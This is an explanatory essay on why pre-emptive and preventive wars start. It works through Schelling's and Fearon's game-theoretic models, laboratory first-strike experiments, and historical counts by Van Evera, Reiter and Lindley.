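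If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters. Peace can then last if it is worth at least as much as a successful surprise attack. Extra weapons on both sides deter attack because they make every war more destructive, including one that opens with a successful surprise.

Now suppose each group has its own slightly blurred estimate of what peace is worth. A group whose estimate falls exactly on the border between waiting and attacking cannot tell whether its rival's estimate is a little higher or a little lower. It has to treat the rival as equally likely to wait or attack. Let V be the value of lasting peace, F the value of striking first, W the value of a war in which both attack at once, and S the value of being the victim. Waiting is then worth (V + S)/2 and attacking (F + W)/2, so between equally armed groups peace lasts only if

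V > F + (W − S).

The last term in the condition is the pre-emptive motive. It remains however small the blur becomes, provided a group can imagine circumstances bad enough to make it attack regardless. In Schelling's table, V is 1, F is h, W is 0 and S is −h, so peace can last only if h is below 0.5. Without the blur or any background danger, peace could last at any h below 1.

Some invented numbers show how weapons can backfire. Let peace be worth 10.

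| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | F + W − S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 6 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Peace lasts |
| More | 5 | 1 | −6 | 12 | Both attack |
| Enough to destroy everything | −90 | −99 | −100 | −89 | Peace lasts |

In the middle row, a successful surprise attack is worth only half as much as peace, and less than it was with few weapons, so neither group wants to attack a peaceful rival. But being attacked by surprise has become so much worse that neither dares to wait. Chassang and Padró I Miquel think this may be why semi-automatic guns seem to fuel civil wars in Africa while nuclear weapons helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting directly. They did not test the idea on data from either case, and it holds only if moderately powerful weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker.

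Small doubts also change the effect of unequal strength. With perfect information, making one group stronger can only make peace harder to keep, because that group is more tempted to attack. When estimates are uncertain, a very unequal balance can be safer than an equal one, because the strong group has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weak group would gain almost nothing by launching one. The weak group still needs enough weapons to make conquering it unattractive.

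### What people did in the laboratory

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested whether fear alone would make people attack. Each participant had 1,500 yen and a button. If neither member of a pair pressed it before time ran out, both kept their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, but the other person lost 1,000 and could no longer press. Half of the 32 participants pressed, according to *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a later replication. When only one member of each pair had a working button, and so had no attack to fear, 1 person out of 26 pressed it, even though a spiteful person could still have paid 100 yen to hurt a stranger.

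These payoffs fit Schelling's table. If both people press and are equally fast, each gets 950 yen on average. On a scale where that is 0 and peace is 1, h is 0.82, so someone who wants only to earn as much as possible should press if the other person is more than 18 per cent likely to press. In the first study, the likelihood was 50 per cent. At that rate, pressing was worth 1,175 yen on average and waiting 1,000, so people had good reason to be afraid.

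Later experiments changed the amounts. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, ran the game with 399 students, who played alone or in groups of three. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* used 176 students at Hokkaido University. The table gives the one-on-one results, with payoffs in yen.

| Experiment | Both wait | First to strike | Victim | h | Striking pays if the danger is above | Share who struck |
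|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first study | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 0.82 | 18% | 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second study | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 0.82 | 18% | 30% |
| Mifune and colleagues | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.60 | 40% | About 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 0.67 | 33% | 19% |

In every row h is above 0.5, so the theory of small doubts predicts that everyone will strike. If the players trusted each other to see that peace was best, nobody would. The actual strike rates fall well between these two extremes. In the 2017 experiment the strikers were mistaken, since waiting was worth about 904 yen on average and striking about 861.

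Most of those 34 strikers do not seem to have been spiteful, as only 5 said they would be happier with a successful strike than with both sides holding back. On a seven-point scale, strikers rated their worry that the other person would press first at 5.5, while the other players rated theirs at 3.7. However, the players answered after the game, when some strikers may have been looking for an excuse. Thirty per cent of men struck, compared with 5 per cent of women, a difference that the 2013 studies had not clearly found.

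The researchers also sorted people into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and in both 2013 and 2017 participants struck members of their own group about as often as outsiders. Mifune and colleagues had groups of three spend five minutes discussing whether to strike. Groups facing other groups struck about as often as individuals facing individuals, so the discussion did not make them less likely to strike. To the researchers' surprise, groups facing a lone individual struck about twice as often. One possible reason is that a group had three times as much money to lose. In another group version, Song (2023) found in *Preemptive Strikes or not* that a possible threat made people feel intense fear and hope but did not change how they behaved.

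*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a first-strike game in which two people build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and cannot strike back. Striking brings no material gain, yet up to 80 per cent of players did it. The experiment found no sign that players struck out of pure nastiness, but they strongly feared that the other player would. Mutual trust reduced the hostility considerably.

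Abbink and colleagues added weapons to this game in a study of 228 students in Australia. In each of 12 rounds, players could buy a "rocket" for one Australian dollar and strike for 1.50. A strike succeeded only if the striker had more rockets. If the numbers were equal, a strike destroyed both players, so equal arsenals worked like retaliatory forces.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
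|---|---|
| Both see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade between the players | 7 of 26 (27%) |

Although 70 per cent of the pairs ended in a strike, the results are close to Chassang and Padró I Miquel's prediction that inequality keeps the peace only when it is large enough to remove the fear. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a rocket apart, and seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets.

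Most of these strikes were closer to preventive than pre-emptive attacks. A player with fewer rockets could not strike successfully that round, so the leader had no immediate attack to fear but did fear being overtaken. The button games are better evidence about pre-emption because both people could strike at any moment. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising side made offers, and a declining side could accept them or fight. The two sides fought less when the coming shift in power was smaller, when the rising side could commit itself, and when they could communicate.

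The attack rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often governments would attack. The stakes were small, since a participant who lost 1,000 yen lost roughly nine dollars. Larger stakes would make both being struck and starting a needless war worse, so it is hard to say whether they would raise or lower the rate of attack. Participants could also attack on better terms than most governments could expect in a war. The button always worked if pressed first, left the other side unable to reply and, in the 2013 studies, cost the striker 7 per cent of their money.

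The comparisons within each experiment are more informative. Strikes almost disappeared when one side could not attack, so fear can make people attack strangers they have no quarrel with. But almost everyone who pressed the button in 2013 did so within the first second, before learning anything about the other person. Governments usually have more time, and they can draw on diplomats, spies and past dealings. Past dealings can increase or reduce distrust, so removing them may have made the participants more or less peaceful than real rivals. Participants in the button games also could not talk to their opponents, so these experiments did not test the remedy that Baliga and Sjöström proposed.

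## The case that first-strike advantages cause wars

The button experiments rewarded whoever struck first, and many political scientists think governments can face a similar temptation. They argue that wars become more frequent, even between states that would rather live in peace, when weapons, geography and military plans reward the side that moves first. Jervis (1978) gave the best-known statement of this view in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

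### When attacking is easier than defending

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell forces built for attack from forces built for defence.

In Jervis's definition, the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Later writers call this offence dominance. In an arms race, the advantage depends on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can do so for less than a dollar, each reaction is smaller than the one before and the race dies away, like the adjustments in Schelling's model when the reaction slopes are below 1. In a crisis, the advantage depends on whether a state's existing forces do better by striking or by absorbing a blow. Jervis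 placed Schelling's reciprocal fear in this second category.

A state that can absorb a surprise attack, like Schelling's country with its bombers safely in the air, can wait to see what its rival does, whereas a state that one blow could destroy may have to act on the first ambiguous sign. When defence is stronger than offence, even a state that expects an attack has no reason to pre-empt, because sending its troops out of their trenches would waste them. It digs in instead, and its rival can do the same without either alarming the other.

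Offence dominance also does harm more gradually. Leaders who expect wars to be short and profitable keep large forces ready, because they expect the fighting to end before their factories can supply more arms. They also recruit allies in peacetime and are quick to read ambiguous evidence as hostile.

If attack and defence need different weapons, a peaceful state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and it can recognise an aggressor's preparations in advance. Fortresses, for example, cannot be used to invade, and Russia's railways, built to a wider gauge than its neighbours', hampered armies crossing the border in either direction. Most weapons are harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its troops. Jervis accepted that no simple definition could separate offensive from defensive weapons,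 though he thought some cases were clear.

Together the two conditions give four situations. The nuclear examples are also his.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defence look alike** | Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors, and crises reward the first blow. Example: both sides have vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | Arming still alarms a rival, but it adds more to one side's safety than it takes from the other's. Example: both sides have well-protected land missiles with one warhead each. |
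| **Forces for attack and defence look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful and will get some warning, but aggression can succeed. Example: both sides have missile submarines that the other can find. | Nobody gains by striking first, and aggressors give themselves away. Example: both sides have missile submarines that the other cannot find. |

Jervis thought that in most periods of history defending had been easier than attacking, but offensive and defensive forces had looked alike. Europe before 1914 came closest to the most dangerous situation, in which attacking is easier and the forces look alike, but only because its leaders misjudged their weapons. Those weapons could have given them the safest situation, in which defending is easier and the forces can be told apart.

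This theory has trouble explaining the 1950s, when vulnerable bombers gave both sides a strong reason to strike first but neither did. Jervis suggested that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood the problem. But American planners, who had made pre-emption central to their war plans, understood it at least in part, so something besides ignorance must have helped to hold them back.

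### What states hide when surprise pays

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, agrees that first-strike advantages cause wars, but he doubts that reciprocal fear is the usual reason. He looked for cases in which one side struck because it thought the other feared an attack and might therefore strike first, and he found one weak example. In 1967 two Israeli officials mentioned that Egypt might strike if it learned of Israel's plans. They did not develop the point, and Van Evera suspects they may have been echoing Schelling's theory, which was well known by then.

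His explanation, which draws on Jervis, is that governments underestimate how threatening they look. A government that thinks it is obviously peaceful will not expect a rival to attack out of fear, so it has one less reason to pre-empt. This misperception makes war less likely here, although it also makes arms races worse.

The direct effects Van Evera finds are simpler. A state may attack because surprise makes victory more likely, as Japan did against Russia in 1904. Or it may expect an attack, for whatever reason, and try to strike first. Mobilising an army first can bring a similar advantage, so he counts that too.

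He thinks the indirect effects are more dangerous and that earlier writers had overlooked them. A state that hopes to gain from surprise must hide its strength, plans and grievances, which its rival would need to know to avoid a war. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn pointed out that an ultimatum expiring at noon could bring an attack at eleven. States that are afraid to issue ultimatums may fight over something the other side would have conceded. Frederick the Great of Prussia attacked Austria in 1740 without first making any demands. His advisers thought Austria might agree to them, but making them would have warned it to prepare.

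Van Evera's most striking example is China's attack on American forces in Korea in November 1950. In October General Douglas MacArthur had sent those forces towards the Chinese border in two columns with mountains between them. In mid-October Mao Zedong saw that the columns were vulnerable to surprise attack, dropped a plan to hold a line across North Korea, and decided to lure them further north. China had been issuing warnings since late September, but now almost stopped. Chinese commanders told some soldiers that their force was smaller than it was and ordered them to surrender, so that they would mislead their interrogators. By mid-November MacArthur believed that China had 60,000 to 70,000 troops in Korea, when it had at least 260,000.

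An open threat on that scale might have stopped the American advance, which President Truman had authorised on condition that China stayed out. But it would have deprived China of the surprise it needed to win. Van Evera therefore thinks the war between them may have been avoidable. His view is plausible but far from certain, since American leaders had already dismissed an explicit warning on 3 October as a bluff.

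Hiding strength can also make a rival overconfident. Before its attack in 1973, Egypt planted newspaper stories that its forces were unready and its missiles barely worked. The deception helped Egypt surprise Israel, but until then Israel saw little reason to make concessions to an enemy that seemed so weak.

Secrecy also protects bad plans from criticism. Britain, France and Israel hid their 1956 attack on Egypt from the United States, so they did not learn beforehand how strongly it would object. Japan's navy did not tell even the country's main decision-making body about its plan to attack Pearl Harbor. Finally, the fear of moving second limits the time for diplomacy, as it did in 1914.

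Van Evera lists seven major wars since 1740 that plausibly would not have started without a first-move advantage or belief in one. He classifies only three of them as pre-emptive: the First World War, Germany's attack on Norway in 1940 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. In the other four, the wars of 1740, 1950, 1956 and 1973, the attackers wanted surprise but did not strike to forestall an attack. If he is right, the reward for striking first has led to war more often through ambition and secrecy than through the mutual fear Schelling described.

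### Real and imagined advantages

Van Evera argues that real first-strike advantages are rare because the attacker must achieve surprise, the surprise must shift the balance of forces enough to matter, and the political backlash must not cancel the gain.

Whether a shift in the balance of forces matters depends on how hard conquest is. Suppose a state has half its rival's forces, and a surprise attack would leave it with twice its rival's. If conquest takes less than a two-to-one advantage, the rival could conquer the state before the attack, and the state could conquer the rival after it. If conquest takes a three-to-one advantage, neither could conquer the other before or after the attack.

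Van Evera thinks that perhaps four of the wars he discusses, those of 1904, 1950, 1967 and 1973, involved a substantial real first-strike advantage. Other surprise attacks achieved little or backfired. Britain's naval strike at the start of its war with France in 1756 captured two ships, and Pearl Harbor succeeded as a raid but roused the United States to fight. Van Evera finds false beliefs in a first-strike advantage much more common, and a leader who holds one will act secretively, hurry or attack just as if the advantage were real.

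### The last step to nuclear war

In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), Jervis found it hard to see how a war as destructive as a nuclear one could start unless at least one side believed that war was inevitable and that striking first was better than striking second. A leader who still saw a good chance of peace would prefer to wait. Once that hope was gone, the only choice would be between striking first and striking second, and even a small first-strike advantage could decide it. A crisis might begin with a quarrel over an ally, a conventional war or a false alarm, but on this reasoning the last step to nuclear war would almost always be pre-emptive. The main exception is a launch that no leader has ordered.

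How easily a leader reaches that point depends on how good peace looks. Jervis complained that the usual analysis of crisis stability leaves this out because it compares only striking first with striking second. In the invented opening payoff table, peace is worth 4 and the first-strike advantage is 3, so a side should wait as long as the chance of an attack is below 50 per cent. If nothing else changed, that threshold would rise to 87.5 per cent if peace were worth 10 and fall to about 17 per cent if it were worth only 3.2. A state content with peace may therefore hold back in a very unstable crisis, while a state that expects its position to collapse may strike for a small advantage. Fear of decline is a preventive motive, but it also makes pre-emption more tempting.

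Jervis thought aggression and long spirals of hostility had caused more past wars than crisis instability, which he did not consider a leading cause. He found it hard to name even one war in which both sides, just after it began, would have agreed to return to the prewar status quo.

### Testing the idea on wars since 1648

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon argued that nobody can measure the overall balance between offence and defence by inspecting weapons. New weapons arrive together, and some help attackers while others help defenders. The same weapon can also affect two countries differently, depending largely on who has learned to use it. Tanks seemed to favour attack in the 1930s because Germany had worked out how to use them and its enemies had not. This was an advantage for Germany over its enemies, not for attack over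 defence. During the Cold War, when both sides in Europe had large tank forces, analysts thought that defence had the advantage.

Van Evera counts alliances and other diplomacy as part of the offense-defense balance, because conquest is harder when other states will join forces against the attacker. Fearon objects that this makes the balance even harder to measure and comes close to explaining peace by saying that states acted to avoid war.

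Fearon judged the offence-defence balance by how wars between evenly matched sides were fought. He took long wars of attrition with few decisive battles as evidence that defence was dominant, and short, decisive wars as evidence that offence was. He applied this test to Jack Levy's list of wars involving great powers, comparing the period before the French Revolution with the period between Napoleon's defeat and the First World War.

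| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

Before the French Revolution, armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses, because an army that bypassed one left its supply lines exposed. Napoleon's mass armies, better roads and later railways made quick victories possible. Great powers fought each other less than a third as often in the nineteenth century as they had before the Revolution, whereas they should have fought more often if offence dominance caused wars.

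Fearon found two facts that fit Jervis's view better. Nuclear weapons, which make their owner almost impossible to conquer, have coincided with a long peace between the strongest powers. Of the 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between neighbours or countries separated by less than 150 miles of water, as we would expect if distance helps the defender. Neither fact is decisive, because wars between great powers had already been getting rarer since 1495, and neighbours have more to quarrel about.

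He explains the peaceful nineteenth century by arguing that offence dominance also makes war a bigger gamble. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction rises with the square root of the share of a region that the ruler controls, so that losing territory hurts more than gaining the same amount pleases. If war is equally likely to end in total victory or total defeat, the ruler will accept a quarter of the region in peace rather than fight. If war is equally likely to end in total victory, total defeat or a stalemate that leaves the ruler with half, the ruler will fight unless they can keep at least 32 per cent in peace.

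Rulers had more to lose after Napoleon. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne because of a war. Fearon cites work by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that between 1815 and 1975, 44 per cent of regimes that started a war and lost it fell violently during the war or within three years.

The comparison is rough, since it includes only four wars between great powers in the later period, and Fearon accepts that better diplomacy after 1815 may explain part of the change. His test also measures how decisive wars were rather than how much striking first helped. France moved first against Prussia in 1870 and was quickly beaten. Fearon's test counts that war towards offence dominance, but it is hardly evidence of a first-strike advantage. His results weaken the broad claim that easy conquest causes war more than the narrower claim about pre-emption.

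Van Evera's argument that leaders' beliefs matter more than the true balance is a possible reply to Fearon. He thinks the real distribution of military power seldom rewards aggression, and that most of the harm comes from leaders who exaggerate how easy conquest is or how much a first blow would achieve. A test based on how wars turned out could miss such mistakes. But Fearon's test captures beliefs to some extent, because leaders tend to expect the next war to resemble the last few. Eighteenth-century princes, for example, expected sieges and mostly fought them.

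The years from 1890 to 1914 are harder for Van Evera to explain. European leaders' faith in attack was strongest then, yet Europe had no major war for 24 years. If false beliefs are as common as he says, leaders must often have held them without going to war. He tested his theory in detail on the conflicts of 1914, 1950 and 1967, which all ended in war, so his evidence cannot show how often the same beliefs did not lead to war. He acknowledged that comparing how often wars began in periods with large and small first-move advantages would take many years.

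Fearon suggests that leaders' belief in the advantage of attacking had two opposite effects before 1914. It made them slow to start a war, because they expected a short, decisive one in which they might lose everything. But once a crisis made war look likely, it pushed them towards war, because they saw value in striking first.

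## The case that states can usually strike a bargain instead

A first-strike advantage gives a government a reason to attack, but governments in a dispute can also negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they don't always do so. Fighting costs both sides lives and money, whoever wins, so both would be better off if they could agree in advance on roughly the result they expect from a war. An explanation of war between rational governments must therefore show what kept them from a deal that both would have preferred, not only that each had something to gain by fighting.

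### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range, which is $40 wide because the two would spend $40 in total on fighting.

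If one of them had an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to that person and nothing to the other. The range would shift to between $60 and $100 for the stronger person, but it would still be $40 wide. Lake and Wan, in a 2025 essay for IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, conclude more generally that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

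The argument assumes the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks it usually can, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Some prizes are harder to split, such as the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that states could bargain even over these. War over a throne is already a lottery, with odds that depend on the armies, so both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds without fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to accept the result, so Powell treats indivisible prizes as a case of the commitment problem, in which a side cannot bind itself to a promise it will later want to break.

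### How large a first-strike advantage must be

Fearon compares pre-emptive war to a standoff between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain by punishing whoever breaks it, but that doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

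To find out when this problem arises between states, suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and let x be A's share in peace. Let p(first) be A's chance of winning a war if A strikes first, and p(second) its chance if B strikes first. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in units of the prize's value.

If A attacks, it expects p(first) − a, so it prefers peace only if

x > p(first) − a.

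If B attacks, B expects 1 − p(second) − b. Its share in peace is 1 − x, so it prefers peace only if

x < p(second) + b.

Some value of x satisfies both conditions only if

p(first) − p(second) < a + b.

States can strike a bargain only if the gap between the two chances of winning is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. The table shows what happens when war costs each side 0.15.

| A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Gap | Least A will accept | Most B will leave A | Settlements |
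|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |

Even in the bottom row, both sides would prefer an even split to war. The split is worth 0.5 to each, while a war in which both attack at once is worth 0.35. But either side could get 0.55 by attacking while the other kept to the deal. As Powell stresses, when the first-strike advantage is large, there are still deals that both sides prefer to war, but none that both would keep.

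This condition for war is hard to meet. The gap can never exceed 1, so no first-strike advantage can close the bargaining range if the combined costs are greater than the value of the prize. Costs can be high relative to the prize because war would be devastating or because the sides have little to gain from beating each other. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a short teaching summary, concludes that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs and that pre-emptive wars should therefore be uncommon.

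Fearon adds that in a purely pre-emptive war, leaders would have to believe that one side would want to attack however they settled their quarrel. He does not find leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first. They had, after all, lived at peace with the same weapons until then. First-strike advantages became a concern only late in the crisis, and leaders still had to weigh them against the political disadvantages of attacking first.

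### Why a smaller advantage still matters

Fearon thinks first-strike advantages contribute to war mainly by narrowing the range, which leaves less room for error. In the table's middle row the range is 0.10 wide. If each side overrates its own chance of winning by more than 0.05, A will insist on more than half the prize and B will refuse to give up half. With no first-strike advantage, each would have to overrate its chances by more than 0.15 before the range disappeared.

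The two sides could correct such mistakes by comparing what they know, but each may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, so words alone are not very convincing. A government may have to do something costly or risky, such as mobilising troops, to show that it is serious. Fearon argues that in 1914 relatively few such steps were enough to commit both sides to war, because leaders' belief in the advantage of striking first had already narrowed the range of deals both would accept.

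The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how a first-strike advantage can also stop governments from correcting a mistake. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same, but Russia saw no need to concede much to a weaker opponent. Japan could not easily change Russia's mind, because the Russians would not have believed claims alone about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. This is the same secrecy that Van Evera describes, and here it prevented a bargain.

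Baliga and Sjöström's survey *Causes of War* (2024) includes a proof that, when one side's strength is secret, some risk of war can remain under any bargaining procedure, even if treaties are binding and neither side gains by striking first. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Only B knows which it is, and A thinks there is a one in five chance that B is strong. War again lowers each side's payoff by 0.15.

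A strong B will not settle for less than 0.65. If B could get that much by claiming to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim. A would then keep only 0.35, less than the 0.53 it would get on average by fighting, so it would refuse. A claim to be strong must therefore carry enough risk of war to deter a weak B from making it. With these numbers, no procedure can reduce the overall chance of war below about 8.6 per cent.

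### Promises about the future

A preventive war can start even if both sides know each other's strength and neither gains from surprise. Suppose B has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 per cent chance from next year onwards, and that war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48 of the prize each year. If B waits, A will have a 70 per cent chance of winning and will fight unless it gets at least 0.56. B would then get at most 0.44 a year, so it attacks now, unless it values this year so highly that a very large share now would make up for smaller shares later.

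Both sides would prefer to share the prize equally for ever. A would promise this today, because fighting now is worth only 0.32 to it, but next year it will be strong enough to demand more. If B's chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, A could demand no more than 0.48 and B would wait.

Fearon points out that the declining side in this argument fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. In 1914, for example, Russia might have wished to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have found it hard to resist using its new power, whatever its intentions at the time. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common and more important than pre-emptive ones. A rising state can sometimes reduce the danger by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory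 were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did.

Powell argues that pre-emptive and preventive wars have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. In preventive war, the shift may come from faster economic growth. In pre-emptive war, it comes from waiting, which gives the rival the chance to strike first. In the bottom row of the earlier table, A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 if it waits and B attacks. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) accept this reasoning but object that such theories are incomplete because they do not show how fighting solves the problem that caused the war.

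Powell also describes how the high cost of deterring an enemy can lead to war, even without a shift in power. Most bargaining models leave this out because they treat peace as free. In 1953 Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the government would then have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best available moment.

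### What the game tables leave out

The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner had already criticised the use of simple games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, to explain war. The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each may leave to chase a hare, especially if they expect the others to leave. Schelling's payoff table has the form of a stag hunt when h is below 1.

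Scholars used these games to argue that much conflict results from the lack of a world government rather than from aggressive intentions. In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, Wagner argued that both games were usually inadequate models of the problem, and that the security dilemma need not have the consequences ascribed to it. He wanted better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. *War and the State* (2025), a review of Wagner's later book of that name, repeats the complaint that both games are misused. It adds that war has only ever required groups able to kill on a large scale, not sovereign states.

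In the middle row of the earlier table, attacking a peaceful B is worth 0.45 to A. A will therefore attack whatever B does if its share in peace is 0.40, but only out of fear that B will attack if its share is 0.50. The weapons are the same in both cases, so which game the two sides are playing depends on the settlement, which they can change. A payoff table that treats the value of peace as fixed leaves out this possibility.

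### A crisis lasting hours

In Schelling's model the two sides can only shoot or wait, while in Fearon's they can also divide the prize. But if equally strong sides split the prize evenly and have the same costs, Schelling's h is the gap between their chances of winning when one strikes first, divided by their combined costs. It is 0.67 in the middle row of the table and 1.33 in the bottom row. Fearon's condition for a settlement is then the same as Schelling's condition that h be less than 1, which means that a side would not attack a rival it knew to be peaceful.

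Neither condition rules out an attack out of fear. With an even split in the middle row, A would lose 0.05 by attacking a peaceful B and 0.10 by waiting if B attacked. A should therefore wait only if it thinks B's chance of attacking is below one in three. If A's share were 0.46, still inside the bargaining range, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent. A state that has accepted a poor deal might therefore keep the peace in normal times but attack during an alarm.

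Fearon doubts that fear alone would cause a war in such a case. He thinks it far-fetched that two states whose only problem was coordination would fail to reach an outcome that both prefer, since they could talk. This view is reasonable for a dispute lasting months, but much less convincing if a radar screen shows incoming missiles and a leader has minutes to respond. Baliga and Sjöström note that war may be unavoidable if one side can launch a surprise attack before the two have signed a treaty, and that there is no time to clear up misunderstandings when a quick response is crucial.

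Schelling's model therefore better describes a crisis lasting hours, unless the two sides have already arranged a way to talk or stand down. This is especially true of nuclear crises, because a first strike might do more to limit the attacker's losses than to improve its chance of winning. Fearon finds that this kind of advantage narrows the bargaining range but creates no commitment problem. A leader who was sure the enemy was about to launch could still have a reason to go first.

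## The count that found only three pre-emptive wars

If a large first-strike advantage can push two states into a war that neither wants, some past wars should have started that way. The political scientist Dan Reiter looked for such wars in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995) and found very few. The title refers to the familiar image of a crisis as a powder keg, in which a small incident could start a war between two armed and frightened sides.

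### Reiter's three wars

Reiter went through a data set of wars between states since 1816. He counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected its enemy to attack soon. Three wars met this definition: the First World War, China's attack on American forces in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

Reiter's count depends heavily on the word "mainly". Governments usually have several reasons for going to war, and the count excludes any war in which fear of an imminent attack was only the second or third reason, even if the war would not have started without it. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages do most of their harm by narrowing the range of deals that both sides would accept, which leaves less room for misjudgement. The main cause of such a war would be the misjudgement, so it would not appear on Reiter's list. His count tests the powder keg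 idea but provides little evidence about this weaker effect.

What the attacker said at the time doesn't help much either. An article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, points out that attackers always call their attacks preventive or pre-emptive and victims always call them aggression. Scholars have to judge what the leaders really believed, and they disagree about it.

Levy thinks even three may be too many. The First World War is an obvious candidate for removal, because Levy sees a preventive motive in Germany's conduct. Van Evera also counted three pre-emptive wars, but his list has Germany's attack on Norway in 1940 in place of China's attack in Korea. Only the wars of 1914 and 1967 are on both lists, so anyone who accepts the doubts about 1914 is left with 1967 as the only war both scholars count.

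### A count of 29 per cent

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties. He concluded that 19 to 33 per cent were pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. Reiter's three pre-emptive wars would be just under 4 per cent of the same list.

Lindley inferred what leaders feared from two standard databases, without studying their fears directly. One database records which state made the first attack in strength. The other records which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to overturn the status quo, and Lindley assumed that all the others were content with it. A contented state has little reason to start a war unless it is afraid, so he treated wars started by contented states against revisionist ones as almost certainly pre-emptive or preventive.

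| | Defender wanted change | Defender was content |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker wanted change** | 9 wars: could be ambition or fear | 53 wars: aggression |
| **Attacker was content** | 15 wars: pre-emptive or preventive | 2 wars: probably pre-emptive or preventive |

The 15 wars in the bottom left give the lower figure of 19 per cent. Adding the 11 uncertain wars brings the total to 26, or 33 per cent.

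To get a best estimate, Lindley compared the two sides' strength using an index of population, industry and military resources. Attackers in the 15 clear cases averaged 45 per cent of the combined strength of both sides, while the aggressors in the other 53 averaged 70 per cent. This fits the idea that frightened states attack because they must, while aggressors wait until they are stronger. If the 11 uncertain wars had all been aggression, adding them to the 15 should have raised the average from 45 to about 56 per cent, but it rose only to 48. That is roughly the result expected if 3 of the 11 were aggression and the other 8 belonged with the 15 clear cases, making 23 wars, or 29 per cent of the total.

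This last step is weak. A preventive attacker is often a declining state that wants to fight while it is still ahead, so there is no good reason to expect it to be the weaker side. An average also can't show which of the 11 wars were preventive, and Lindley calls the numbers suggestive rather than definitive.

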